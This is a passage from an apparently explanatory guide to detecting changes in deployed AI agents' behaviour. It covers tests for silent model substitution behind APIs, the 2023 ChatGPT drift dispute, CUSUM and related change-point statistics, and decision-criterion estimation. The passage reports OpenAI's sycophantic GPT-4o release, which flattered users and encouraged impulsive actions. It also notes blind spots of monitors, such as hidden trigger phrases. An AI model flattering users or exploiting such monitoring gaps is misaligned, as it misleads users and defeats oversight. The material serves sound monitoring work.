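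They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity. All five versions became more toxic. One of them, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a version that someone else had deliberately trained to refuse less. With the tolerance ε set to 0.0038, the difference produced by changing only the sampling settings, tests of up to 4,000 prompts detected all five changes. When the tolerance was close to the actual size of a change, the tests detected it much less often, as they should.

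The second experiment tested translation from English into Spanish and French. Richter and colleagues measured how much Llama 3's scores changed when they added a few worked examples to the prompt, and set ε to that amount. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23, a model built for many languages, and detected the difference after only 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 runs. This was an easy case because the average translation score rose from 0.17 to 0.30. The toxicity results are a better guide to how many prompts it takes to detect a subtle change.

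It is more sensible to set the tolerance by the effect of a harmless change, such as different sampling settings, than by sampling error. But the neural network receives only the scores. If an agent starts approving different requests in the same proportion, the distribution of scores stays the same and the method misses the change, as McNemar's test does. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test isn't designed for changes confined to rare inputs, such as those containing a hidden trigger phrase.

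### The Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space

Some answers are hard to reduce to an action or a score. The 99 simulated members of Congress, for example, answered in sentences. To compare them over time, Bridgeford and Helm developed the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space, which they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

At each of the 14 dates, every agent answered 100 questions per topic, 25 times each. A separate model turned each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The researchers averaged the 25 embeddings for each question and calculated the distance between every two combinations of agent and date. They then placed all 1,386 combinations on a three-dimensional map that preserves these distances as well as possible. The test statistic is the distance an agent moves on the map between two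 dates.

To calculate the p-value, they pool an agent's answers from both dates, randomly reassign them to the two dates and recalculate the distance. In simulations with a target false-alarm rate of 5%, this test flagged 5–10% of unchanged agents, and repeating each question more times lowered the rate. A second test covers a group of agents and randomly swaps each agent's two dates. Like McNemar's test, it assumes that an unchanged agent's two results were equally likely to come in either order. Its false-alarm rate stayed close to 5%.

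The researchers ranked the 13 intervals between consecutive dates by how far the agents moved on average, then checked whether the largest movements came close to April 2021, the middle of the first two years of the pandemic. The rank correlation was 0.51 (p = 0.014) for public health questions, 0.34 (p = 0.11) for general politics, and 0.01 for the control questions about candy and chocolate.

The contrast with candy supports the claim that the method detects changes in opinion, not just a general change in how politicians tweet. The contrast with general politics is much weaker evidence, because a gap of 0.17 between two correlations could easily arise by chance with only 13 intervals.

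Because the questions were fixed, the caseload could not explain any change in the agents' answers, but the retrieved material still could, since the tweets they read had changed while their language model had not. If the refund agent looks up the shop's returns policy before deciding, a rewritten policy page can change its answers to identical requests. To test the model alone, an operator has to keep those pages fixed as well as the requests.

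### Whether an API still serves the same model

Many operators use a model through a provider's API, an interface that lets one program use another, and can't directly tell whether the provider has replaced the model or compressed it to save money. Several teams have built tests to detect such changes.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compare a provider's answers with those of the original model. They ask both to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages, about ten times each, and measure how often two continuations have the same token (word fragment) in the same position. If continuations from the same source resemble each other more than continuations from different sources, the provider's and the original model's output distributions differ.

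In simulations with compressed or watermarked models, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It could also detect that a model had received extra training on computer code, even though the passages were unrelated to code. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed from the published model's.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs far less text. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, because a server processes several customers' requests together and may use different hardware each time, so the test compares averages over many requests.

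It can detect a single step of additional training. At the prices they used, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. However, only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned the probabilities.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. They asked four providers about earlier suspicions. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

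*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares embeddings of the answers with a baseline. In controlled trials, it detected a new model, a compressed model and different server software at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a small change in the randomness setting. In December 2025, it flagged a change in a service run by Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed. Stability Monitor was right that the service had changed, but there is no reason to think that the model's decision criteria had changed.

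Tests that compare text have the same problem when a provider adds hidden instructions to each request. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares tool choices instead. It offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and records which one the model picks. The audit runs 20 such situations 50 times each and calculates the statistic T from above, apart from a constant factor. It distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 models and raised no false alarm when comparing each model with itself.

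They then gave five small models various hidden instructions, the shortest of which was a single blank space. Of the 15 comparisons, Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a different model in 10 (67%) and AgentProv in one (7%). AgentProv's error rate is uncertain because there were so few comparisons (the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2% to 32%), but the difference between the methods is convincing.

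These count as errors only because the audit tests whether the model is the same. An operator checking whether the agent still behaves the same way may want to know about hidden instructions, since they could make it stricter. A preference between calendar tools also wouldn't show whether an agent has become stricter about late returns.

Honest providers serve the same model in many legitimate ways, so the null hypothesis in *API-TAIL* (2026) covers a set of acceptable distributions instead of one. The test stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest services in the main comparison and could detect a provider that substituted another model in 10% of requests. AgentProv is less sensitive to partial substitution. In both pairs of OpenAI models that Wang and colleagues tried, a provider that served the genuine model half the time passed the audit.

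A pass is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies Model Equality Testing to unofficial resellers, cautions that a pass doesn't prove the reseller serves the promised model, because the test covers only the prompts it used. These tests are most useful as a first check that needs few resources. When one raises an alarm, the operator can rerun the refund requests to see whether the decisions have changed too.

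### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early use of repeated test cases, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. The results caused a dispute about what kind of change the paper had found. Many people took the drop as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

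Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 test numbers in the version of the study they examined were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 shifted the other way. The models usually had not carried out the divisions needed to find the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the models' behaviour had changed but that the study gave no evidence of lost capability.

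A later abstract of the study describes the task as distinguishing primes from composites and gives the 84% figure. If the numbers included a substantial share of each, 84% is better than guessing, so the two accounts don't fully agree. One possible reason is that Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, which are the easiest to recognise. Their main point still holds for the original test. A set with only one kind of case can't show whether a model has lost an ability or started to favour the other answer.

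The same applies to refunds. If every test request deserves approval, a rise in denials could mean that the agent has become stricter or that it has become worse at judging requests, so the shop also needs test requests that deserve denial. A stricter agent would deny more of both kinds, while an agent with poorer judgment would deny more of the good requests and approve more of the bad ones.

The study's test for computer code was similarly narrow, because code passed only if it would run exactly as the model had written it. The June version of GPT-4 added text that wasn't code to its output, which counted as a failure even if the code itself was correct. The added text could still break a customer's software, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of capability. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI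 Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

Results can also depend on the wording of a test case. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether such a test measures the model or reflects the prompt. An operator can check for this by wording each request in several ways, but the versions of one request don't count as independent cases.

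### The GPT-4o sycophancy release

Even a careful set of test cases can miss a large change if none of the cases covers it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing didn't prevent this. Before the release, the company ran its standard sets of test questions, including ones about behaviour, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released it.

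The update reached all users on 25 April. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from how people were using the model that something was wrong, and it began to restore the previous version the next day.

The user trial was probably a poor safeguard against gaps in the test questions, because it relied on measures such as how often people clicked "thumbs up". OpenAI had added the same kind of feedback to the model's training, and the company acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The trial therefore probably gave higher scores to the agreeable behaviour it should have helped detect.

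OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy. When an operator adds new cases to a fixed set, it has no earlier answers to compare them with. If the shop starts to worry in the autumn that its agent gives in to angry customers, it can write 50 angry requests, but it can learn how the spring version would have answered them only if that version is still available. It therefore helps to include some cases from the start on matters that nobody yet suspects, and to keep the old version running for as long as the provider allows.

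## Establishing when the change happened

The comparisons so far require someone to choose two periods first. Spring and autumn were convenient for the refund agent, but an agent can change at any time, and the shop would like to know within days. It needs a method that checks the history as it grows and, after an alarm, a way to work back to the date of the change.

### Why repeated tests fail

Suppose the shop compares each day's refunds with the spring baseline and raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05. If the days are independent, an unchanged agent triggers an alarm on average one day in 20. The probability of at least one false alarm is 79% within 30 days and nearly 100% within a year.

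The shop could instead pool all the decisions since monitoring began and retest the growing total. The tests then share data, so false alarms build up more slowly. With batches of equal size, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten tests and 32% after fifty. It still approaches 100% as testing continues, because the random swings in a running total, measured in standard errors, eventually exceed any fixed limit.

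The betting test for behavioural shifts keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below 5%. However, the test's imaginary gambler, who bets that the agent's behaviour has changed, loses money while it stays the same. Suppose 2% of the agent's decisions are unapproved actions and the gambler bets on a rise to 4%. After 5,000 ordinary decisions, a stake of 1 has typically shrunk to about 0.00000000000002. If the rate then rises to 4%, the gambler needs about 4,000 more decisions to get back to 1.

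### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, discards those losses. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial quality control. It keeps one number, S, which starts at zero and changes with every decision:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + log L(t))

L(t) = π₁(a|x) / π₀(a|x)

π₀ is the agent's normal policy and π₁ is the changed policy that the operator wants to detect. The likelihood ratio L(t) is above 1 if the latest action is more probable under π₁ and below 1 if it is more probable under π₀. A ratio above 1 raises S and a ratio below 1 lowers it, but CUSUM resets S to zero whenever it would fall below zero. The operator raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold, h.

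For a rise in unapproved actions from 2% to 4%, each unapproved action adds ln(0.04/0.02) ≈ 0.693. Every other decision adds ln(0.96/0.98) ≈ −0.021. A short stretch of history might look like this:

| Decisions | Change in the sum | S afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unapproved | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| 20 others | −0.41 | 0.28 |
| 1 unapproved | +0.69 | 0.97 |
| 50 others | −1.03 | 0 |
| 1 unapproved | +0.69 | 0.69 |

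About 34 ordinary decisions cancel out one unapproved action. S therefore tends to rise if unapproved actions make up more than about 2.9% of decisions, and otherwise stays close to zero.

The ratio compares two policies for the same case, so that case's share of the caseload cancels out. This works only if π₀ and π₁ depend on the case. The example above uses one rate for every decision, so a month with many large refunds could push S up. The shop should score only the decisions that needed approval, or use a separate rate for each kind of request.

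### The threshold and the delay

CUSUM will eventually raise an alarm even if the agent never changes, because S restarts every time it returns to zero. The operator can therefore choose the average run length, which is the mean number of decisions before a false alarm, but not a lifetime false-alarm probability. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts that in 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden paired the average run length with the worst-case expected delay in detecting a change, which assumes that the change comes at the least favourable moment, after the least favourable history. A good method keeps this delay short for a given average run length.

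With a threshold of h, the average run length is at least e^h decisions, so a threshold of ln(10,000) gives at least 10,000. This follows from a betting argument in which a new gambler joins at every decision with a stake of 1, and all the gamblers bet on the changed policy at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. After t decisions, the gamblers have put in t and, because the odds are fair, still hold t between them on average. Their joint wealth therefore takes at least e^h decisions, on average, to reach e^h. Whenever S is above zero, the richest gambler holds e^S, which can't be more than the joint wealth, so S takes at least as long to reach h.

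For false alarms no more often than once in 10,000 decisions on average, then, h = ln(10,000) ≈ 9.21 is enough. After a change, S rises at an average rate equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the old. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the resulting approximation:

average delay ≈ h / D(π₁‖π₀)

For a rise to 4%, the divergence is 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 ≈ 0.0079 per decision, so the delay is 9.21/0.0079 ≈ 1,160 decisions.

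| Rate of unapproved actions after the change | Divergence per decision | Average delay | Extra unapproved actions before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0022 | 4,160 decisions | 42 |
| 4% | 0.0079 | 1,160 decisions | 23 |
| 10% | 0.084 | 110 decisions | 9 |

The smallest change in the table does the most damage before anyone hears of it.

No other statistic can do much better once false alarms are rare. According to *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020), Lorden showed that the best achievable delay is of the order of the logarithm of the average run length, divided by the divergence. An operator can therefore make false alarms ten times rarer by adding only ln(10) ≈ 2.3 to the threshold, which here increases the delay by a quarter.

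The bound e^h is very cautious, though. For the rise from 2% to 4%, a threshold of 9.21 gives a false alarm about once in two million decisions. If the shop can accept one in 10,000, it can lower h to about 4.0, which cuts the average delay from about 1,160 decisions to about 410. The shop can find this lower threshold by simulating many long histories of an unchanged agent and counting how often each threshold gives an alarm.

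The operator also has to decide which change to look for. CUSUM is the optimal rule if the new behaviour is known, as *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection* (2025) states, but it can do badly if the operator guesses the new behaviour wrong. With h at 9.21, a CUSUM designed for a rise to 4% takes about 180 decisions to detect a rise to 10%, while one designed for 10% takes about 110. Designing for too large a change is worse. A CUSUM designed for a rise to 10% climbs only if unapproved actions exceed about 5% of decisions, so after a rise to 4% it keeps sinking back to zero and may run for a very long time without an alarm. It is safer to design for the smallest change that matters. Detecting a fall in the rate requires a second CUSUM with its own scores.

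### When the new behaviour is unknown

The generalized likelihood ratio uses an estimate of the new rate of unapproved actions instead of a guess. For every possible starting point in the history, the analyst calculates the rate since then and multiplies the number of decisions by the divergence between that rate and the baseline. The largest product is the test statistic. For example, if 12 of the latest 200 decisions are unapproved, the estimated rate is 6% and the score for that starting point is 200 × 0.0267 ≈ 5.3. Searching over all rates and starting points finds more accidental patterns than a single CUSUM does, so the threshold has to be higher. The method also requires repeated passes over old decisions, so operators often limit the search to a recent window.

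A simpler approach is to run several CUSUMs side by side, for rises to 3%, 4%, 6% and 10%. If each has a threshold of ln(40,000) ≈ 10.6, their combined average run length is still at least 10,000. The delay is about 15% longer than for a single CUSUM with the right target, which seems acceptable given that this approach avoids having to guess the target.

E-processes relax the assumptions about normal behaviour too. The gambler's wealth in the test for behavioural shifts is an example of an e-process. Its expected value is at most 1 whenever the operator decides to stop, provided the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis no longer has to be an exact rate. Suppose it is that the agent never has more than a 2% chance of an unapproved action, given everything that has happened so far. Let y be 1 for an unapproved action and 0 otherwise. Each decision then multiplies the wealth by

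1 + λ(y − 0.02)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen in advance from between 0 and 50. If the chance is 2% or less, the gambler can't expect to profit, even if the chance varies from case to case. With λ at about 1.02, the factors are the same as CUSUM's likelihood ratios for a rise to 4%.

An e-detector turns this into a method for finding changes. It starts a new e-process at every decision and adds up their wealth:

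M(t) = (M(t−1) + 1) × (1 + λ(y − 0.02))

The argument about the gamblers also applies to this sum, so raising an alarm when the sum reaches 10,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 decisions. CUSUM's guarantee counts only the richest gambler, so a threshold based on it produces far fewer false alarms than permitted. The sum produces nearly as many as permitted and detects the rise from 2% to 4% after roughly 500 decisions on average. Its threshold can be set without simulation.

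Refund amounts are harder to model than a yes-or-no action, so the shop might want to monitor the agent's average refund without assuming a distribution for the amounts. *Dual Representation of Minimum Divergence Under Integral Constraints* (2026) covers changes in the mean in this setting. It follows a construction of Lorden's, which starts a new test in every round and raises an alarm as soon as any test rejects. Each test measures the smallest divergence between the observations and any distribution that has the old mean. If even the closest such distribution fits badly, the mean has probably changed. The average run length is at least 1/α, where α limits each test's probability of ever rejecting by mistake. The main obstacle is computing the smallest divergence quickly, and the paper's mathematical result helps with this.

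Conformal test martingales need no baseline rate or model of the decisions, because they test only whether the decisions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them was equally probable. The analyst gives each decision a strangeness score, such as the size of a refund the agent made without asking, and calculates p, the share of scores so far that are at least as high, breaking ties at random. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A gambler who bets that strange decisions will become more common can multiply the wealth by 0.5/√p after each decision. A decision in the top 1% multiplies it by at least 5, and one in the middle by about 0.7. The same restarting methods then turn the wealth into an alarm.

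The test's weakness is that exchangeability can break for many reasons other than a change in the agent's policy, such as a Christmas rush of expensive returns. The test also ranks each score against the whole history so far, including decisions made after the change. Decisions that look strange in the first week of a new policy therefore look ordinary by the tenth, and a test that hasn't raised an alarm by then may never do so.

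### Bayesian online change-point detection

None of these methods gives the probability that the agent has changed. To calculate it, the operator must assume how often agents change. Bayesian online change-point detection assumes a probability H that a change occurs at any given decision, and tracks the probability of every possible run length, which is the number of decisions since the last change.

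For each new decision, the method first calculates how probable the action was under each possible run length. If the current run has lasted n decisions and u of them were unapproved, a reasonable estimate of the probability that the next one will be unapproved is (u + 1)/(n + 50), which starts at 2% and moves towards the observed rate. The method then multiplies the probability of each run length by the probability of the action under that run length. Finally, it moves a share H of the total to a run length of zero, to allow for a change at that point, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

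The result is a probability for each possible date of the change and an estimate of the new rate. For example, an operator can learn that there is an 80% chance the agent changed in the past week, most likely on Thursday.

The same reasoning applies to alarms from the other methods. When the e-detector for a rise to 4% first reaches 10,000, the probability that the agent has really changed is about one half if such changes happen about once in 10,000 decisions, but only about one in eleven if they happen once in 100,000. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate before switching the agent off.

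H is usually a guess, and the method gives no guarantee about false alarms if the guess or the prediction model is wrong. After the method detects a change, it uses the new behaviour as its baseline, so a high probability of "no recent change" doesn't mean that the agent still behaves as it did earlier in its history.

### Correlated decisions and uncertain baselines

Repeated decisions within a session cause extra false alarms in CUSUM, as they do in the chi-squared test. If the agent always repeats its first answer in sessions of five decisions, an unapproved session adds 3.5 to S, where a single unapproved decision would add 0.69. Three such sessions close together push S past a threshold of 9.21. The average run length drops from about two million decisions to under 4,000, below the minimum of 10,000 that the threshold is supposed to guarantee.

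As similar remedies, the operator can count each session once or set the threshold by simulating histories from whole baseline sessions. The e-process above allows some dependence, but not this kind, because after one unapproved action in a session, the chance of another exceeds 2%.

Kleiber (2017), in *Structural Change in (Economic) Time Series*, describes the usual correction in economics, which divides by an estimate of the long-run variance. This is the variance of the running total once correlations between neighbouring observations are included. In his example, the annual flow of the Nile at Aswan from 1871 to 1970 seems strongly correlated from year to year, with a coefficient of 0.51. But the flow dropped to a lower level in 1898, and no correlation remains once the model allows for that drop. The apparent correlation came from the high values before the drop and the low values after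 it. An analyst who estimates the correlation from a period that contains a change may therefore overcorrect and miss the change.

Smoothing causes a related problem, because it can create patterns in random numbers. Many dashboards show seven-day averages, and neighbouring averages share six days of data. Kleiber reports a dispute about whether Europe had a "little ice age". Two economic historians, Kelly and Ó Gráda, found no sustained fall in average temperatures before 1900. One explanation for the dispute is that climatologists customarily smooth their data first. The tests in this section should run on the raw decisions.

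The baseline rate is also an estimate. If 20 of 1,000 baseline decisions were unapproved, the observed rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. If the true rate was 2.5% all along, a threshold of 4.0 produces a false alarm about once in 2,500 decisions instead of once in 10,000. The lower threshold therefore makes sense only with a long baseline period.

### Baselines that move

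One way to keep a baseline current is to update it constantly, for example by comparing each week with the week before or with a running average that gives recent weeks more weight. This reduces alarms about harmless seasonal changes, but it can also hide a slow change completely.

Suppose the refund agent makes 1,000 decisions a week, and its denial rate starts at 10% and rises by 0.1 percentage points each week. Chance alone makes the difference between consecutive weeks vary by about 1.3 points, so a rise of 0.1 is too small to detect. After a year, the agent denies 15.2% of requests, but comparing each week with the one before would probably not have revealed the trend. Comparing the latest week with the first would show a difference of 5.2 points, about 3.5 standard errors.

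A running average has the same flaw. If the baseline moves a tenth of the way towards each new week's figure, and the denial rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, the gap between the latest week and the baseline levels off at 0.1/0.1 = 1 point. The agent could eventually deny half of all requests without the gap ever exceeding 1 point.

The operator can prevent this by keeping a frozen baseline next to the moving one. The moving baseline is better at detecting sudden changes, and the frozen one is better at detecting slow changes. The frozen baseline will become outdated when the shop changes its refund rules, but it should be replaced only when somebody decides to do so and records the decision.

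### Dating a change in retrospect

An alarm comes some time after the change. CUSUM roughly estimates the date of the change as the last moment before the alarm when S was zero. An analyst who has the whole history can get a better estimate by trying every possible date.

Suppose unapproved actions per 1,000 decisions were 20, 19, 22, 38, 41 and 40 in six successive weeks. For each possible break, the analyst calculates the average before and after it, then adds up each week's squared distance from the average on its side of the break. The best choice is the break with the lowest total. This is clearly the one after the third week, which gives 9.3, compared with 239 for a break one week earlier or later.

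Every history has a best-fitting date, however, even if nothing changed. The analyst therefore also needs a structural-break test, which checks whether two levels fit much better than one. The usual measure is the F-statistic, the improvement in fit relative to the remaining noise. For a single date chosen in advance, an F-statistic above about 3.8 is significant at the 5% level in a long series. The Quandt likelihood ratio test instead searches all dates except those in the first and last 15% of the history and uses the highest F-statistic, which must exceed about 8.7 to be significant at the same level.

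The date of the change is still uncertain. When unapproved actions rise from 2% to 4%, the 95% confidence interval for the date extends several hundred decisions in either direction, because it takes that many decisions to tell the two rates apart. If they rise to 10% instead, the interval extends fewer than a hundred decisions either way. Collecting another year of history afterwards hardly helps, because it makes the estimates of the two rates more precise but adds no decisions close to the change.

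When there may be several breaks, the analyst also has to choose how many to fit. A common approach in Kleiber's survey is to find the best dates for each possible number of breaks, then choose the number using a criterion that penalises each extra break. For the Nile, this gives a single break in 1898, which Kleiber attributes to the opening of the Aswan dam. For quarterly oil prices since 1947, it gives breaks at the end of 1973 and in the spring of 1979, which match the Arab oil embargo and the beginning of the Iranian revolution.

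These successes involve large jumps. Later in the oil series, prices rose gradually, and the methods disagreed because a series of steps describes a slope poorly. One algorithm with its recommended settings found 35 breaks, and Kleiber doubts that all of them matter. When he reanalysed the volatility of Hong Kong's stock market, he recovered only one of three dates from an earlier study. A break in August 1997 appeared almost every time, but most of the other dates moved when he changed the minimum distance between breaks or the maximum number of breaks. An analyst who dates a change in an agent should try several settings and trust the dates that appear under most of them.

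### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Economists have used break dates to infer a change in decision-making that nobody had recorded. Software that sets petrol prices with machine learning became widely available in Germany in 2017, but there was no public list of stations using it. Assad, Clark and colleagues note in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (2022) that such information is rarely available for any industry. The prices were public, because German stations must report every price change to a government agency in real time.

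Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for stations whose pricing had changed in the ways one would expect from the software. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarised the method and results while the full article awaited publication in the *Journal of Political Economy*. The researchers followed four features of each station's prices:

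- how often the price changed in a day
- how quickly the station responded to competitors' price changes
- how strongly it reacted to shocks in the price of crude oil
- how strongly it reacted to shocks in the local weather

For each feature at each station, they found the week with the highest F-statistic. They counted a station as an adopter if the weeks for at least two of the four features fell within four weeks of each other. A single feature could shift for many reasons, such as a new competitor across the road, but most of these wouldn't change several features at once. About 20% of stations met this criterion, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software's promotional materials suggest it became widely available.

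The researchers then estimated how adoption affected margins, the difference between a station's selling price and its costs. Simply comparing stations could mislead, because a station with a better manager might both buy the software and earn more. They therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted. This share indicated whether the brand's headquarters supported the software, which shouldn't depend on any one station's manager. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%, with a much stronger effect at stations with local competitors than at those without. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted, compared with markets where none did.

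These results depend on having identified the right stations, and nobody has checked the classification against a record of who bought the software. The evidence for it is indirect. Most breaks came when expected, and Clark and Ershov add that the gain in margins is in line with what software developers claim in other settings. They also recommend that competition authorities carry out a census of pricing software, which would allow the classification to be checked.

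Timing is the better of the two arguments. Pairs of breaks that fell close together by chance would be spread over the whole period, but these bunch in the summer of 2017. The bunching can't rule out some other event that summer that altered the pricing of many stations at once. If the best weeks for four unrelated features were scattered at random over 100 weeks, at least two would lie within four weeks of each other about 44% of the time. Anyone who copies the rule should therefore first discard breaks that fail the Quandt test.

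The choice of features also matters. In a draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three features, including the average size of price changes, and required breaks in two of them. That version classified noticeably more stations as adopters and found a smaller effect on margins. In both versions, most breaks came in mid-2017, so the date seems more reliable than the list of adopters.

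The shop could use the same approach if it suspects that a provider has replaced the model behind its refund agent without announcing it. It might track the share of denials, the number of tool calls per request, the length of the agent's messages and how often the agent asks for approval, and look for breaks in several of these within a few days of each other. Unlike the economists, the shop can test the method first, because it knows when it changed its own prompts and tools. It can count how many of those dates the method finds and how many breaks it reports at other times.

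## Estimating the criterion from the choices

Once an analyst has dated a change, they can estimate the agent's criterion separately before and after it. The refund agent might have started to demand stronger evidence, give less weight to receipts, or decide more erratically. Any of these could raise denials by three points, but the shop would fix each one differently.

### Strictness and judgment

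An agent that approves more refunds may have lowered its threshold, or it may have become worse at telling good requests from bad ones. Signal detection theory can distinguish these two explanations. It assumes that each request produces a score inside the agent, that good requests score higher on average, and that the agent approves every request whose score exceeds a threshold. In the standard version, the scores of good and bad requests follow two bell curves of equal width.

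Suppose the shop has test requests for which it knows the right answer:

| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Good requests that the agent approves (H) | 84% | 93% |
| Bad requests that the agent approves (F) | 16% | 31% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Threshold, c | 0 | −0.5 |

The last two rows come from the first two:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. In the spring, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(16%) ≈ −1, so the two curves are 2 standard deviations apart and the threshold is halfway between them. In the autumn, z(93%) ≈ 1.48 and z(31%) ≈ −0.50. The curves are still about 2 standard deviations apart, but the threshold has moved half a standard deviation towards leniency. The agent distinguishes good requests from bad ones as well as before, but it has become easier to satisfy.

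If correct approvals had instead fallen to 69% and wrong ones had risen to 31%, d′ would have dropped to 1 and c would have stayed at 0. The agent's judgment would have worsened, but it would have been no more lenient than before.

With 200 good and 200 bad requests in each season, the 95% confidence interval for the change in c runs from about −0.7 to −0.3, so the agent has almost certainly become more lenient. The interval for the change in d′ runs from about −0.45 to 0.4, so a moderate decline in the agent's ability to tell good requests from bad is still possible.

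Both formulas need known right answers, which an ordinary decision history rarely contains. A shop may discover that it paid a dishonest customer, but an honest customer whose request it denied may give up. Staff can label a random sample of requests without seeing what the agent decided, if they apply the same standard in both seasons. If the staff become stricter, an unchanged agent will appear to have become more lenient. The sample must also include both good and bad requests, because nobody can calculate d′ or c from H alone.

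The calculation of d′ also assumes that the two curves have equal widths. If the scores of bad requests vary more than those of good ones, moving the threshold changes the calculated d′ even though the agent's judgment is the same. The analyst can use escalations to check this, because an agent with three actions has two thresholds. This allows d′ to be calculated once from approvals alone and once from approvals and escalations together. If the two values clearly differ, the curves have different widths.

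### Weights on the features of a case

Signal detection theory reduces a request to a single score and leaves open what goes into it. A logistic choice model estimates the weights behind the score. It is the SoftMax rule for two options:

π(approve|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁f₁(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x))))

The analyst chooses the features, and a standard program finds the weights that make the recorded decisions most probable. The constant w₀ represents general leniency. The model describes only what the agent does, so the analyst doesn't need to know which decisions were right.

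Here is an agent that decides 100 requests of each of four kinds in each season:

| Kind of request | Approved in spring | Approved in autumn |
|---|---|---|
| No receipt, new customer | 27 | 27 |
| Receipt, new customer | 73 | 38 |
| No receipt, regular customer | 38 | 73 |
| Receipt, regular customer | 82 | 82 |
| Total | 220 | 220 |

The total hasn't changed, but the fitted weights have swapped. In the spring they were about 2 for a receipt and 0.5 for a regular customer, and in the autumn they were about 0.5 and 2. A receipt therefore multiplied the odds of approval by about 7.4 (e²) in the spring and by about 1.6 (e^0.5) in the autumn.

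The likelihood-ratio test for transition tables also works here. It compares one set of weights for both seasons with a separate set for each:

G² = 2(ln L_separate − ln L_shared)

Here L is the probability that a fitted model gives to the recorded decisions. The test has three degrees of freedom, one for each weight that may differ, including w₀. The statistic is about 51, so p is far below 0.001.

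Features missing from the log, such as photographs, can also distort the weights. If customers with receipts tend to send photographs, the weight on receipts includes part of the photographs' effect, and it will change if those customers stop sending photographs.

### Altered weights and altered randomness

Suppose every estimated weight halves, including w₀. The agent might care half as much about everything, or it might rank requests as before but act on its ranking less reliably. In the SoftMax rule, β multiplies the whole score, so we can estimate only the products β·w₀, β·w₁ and so on from its choices. Halving the weights gives the same probabilities in every case as halving β, so no number of decisions can distinguish the two explanations.

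A change in β doesn't alter the ratios between weights. In the table above, receipts went from four times the weight of regular custom to a quarter of it, which altered randomness can't cause. An analyst can therefore fit a third model, in which the autumn weights are the spring weights multiplied by one common factor. If this model fits about as well as the model with separate weights, altered randomness is enough to explain the change. If it fits much worse, the agent has changed how it weighs one feature against another.

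A common factor below 1 can mean that the agent has become erratic, but it can also come from changes in something the log doesn't record, because a logistic model counts all unrecorded influences on the decision as randomness. For example, if the quality of customers' photographs starts to vary more, the recorded features predict the decisions less well, and all their weights shrink. The log of sampling settings helps distinguish these causes, because it shows whether somebody raised the temperature, the setting that controls a language model's randomness.

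Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, separated weights from randomness in twelve language models. They offered each model pairs of investments, described by expected return μ and standard deviation σ, and required a one-letter answer. They asked every question again with the labels swapped, which cancels any preference for a position. Their model assumes that an investment has the value

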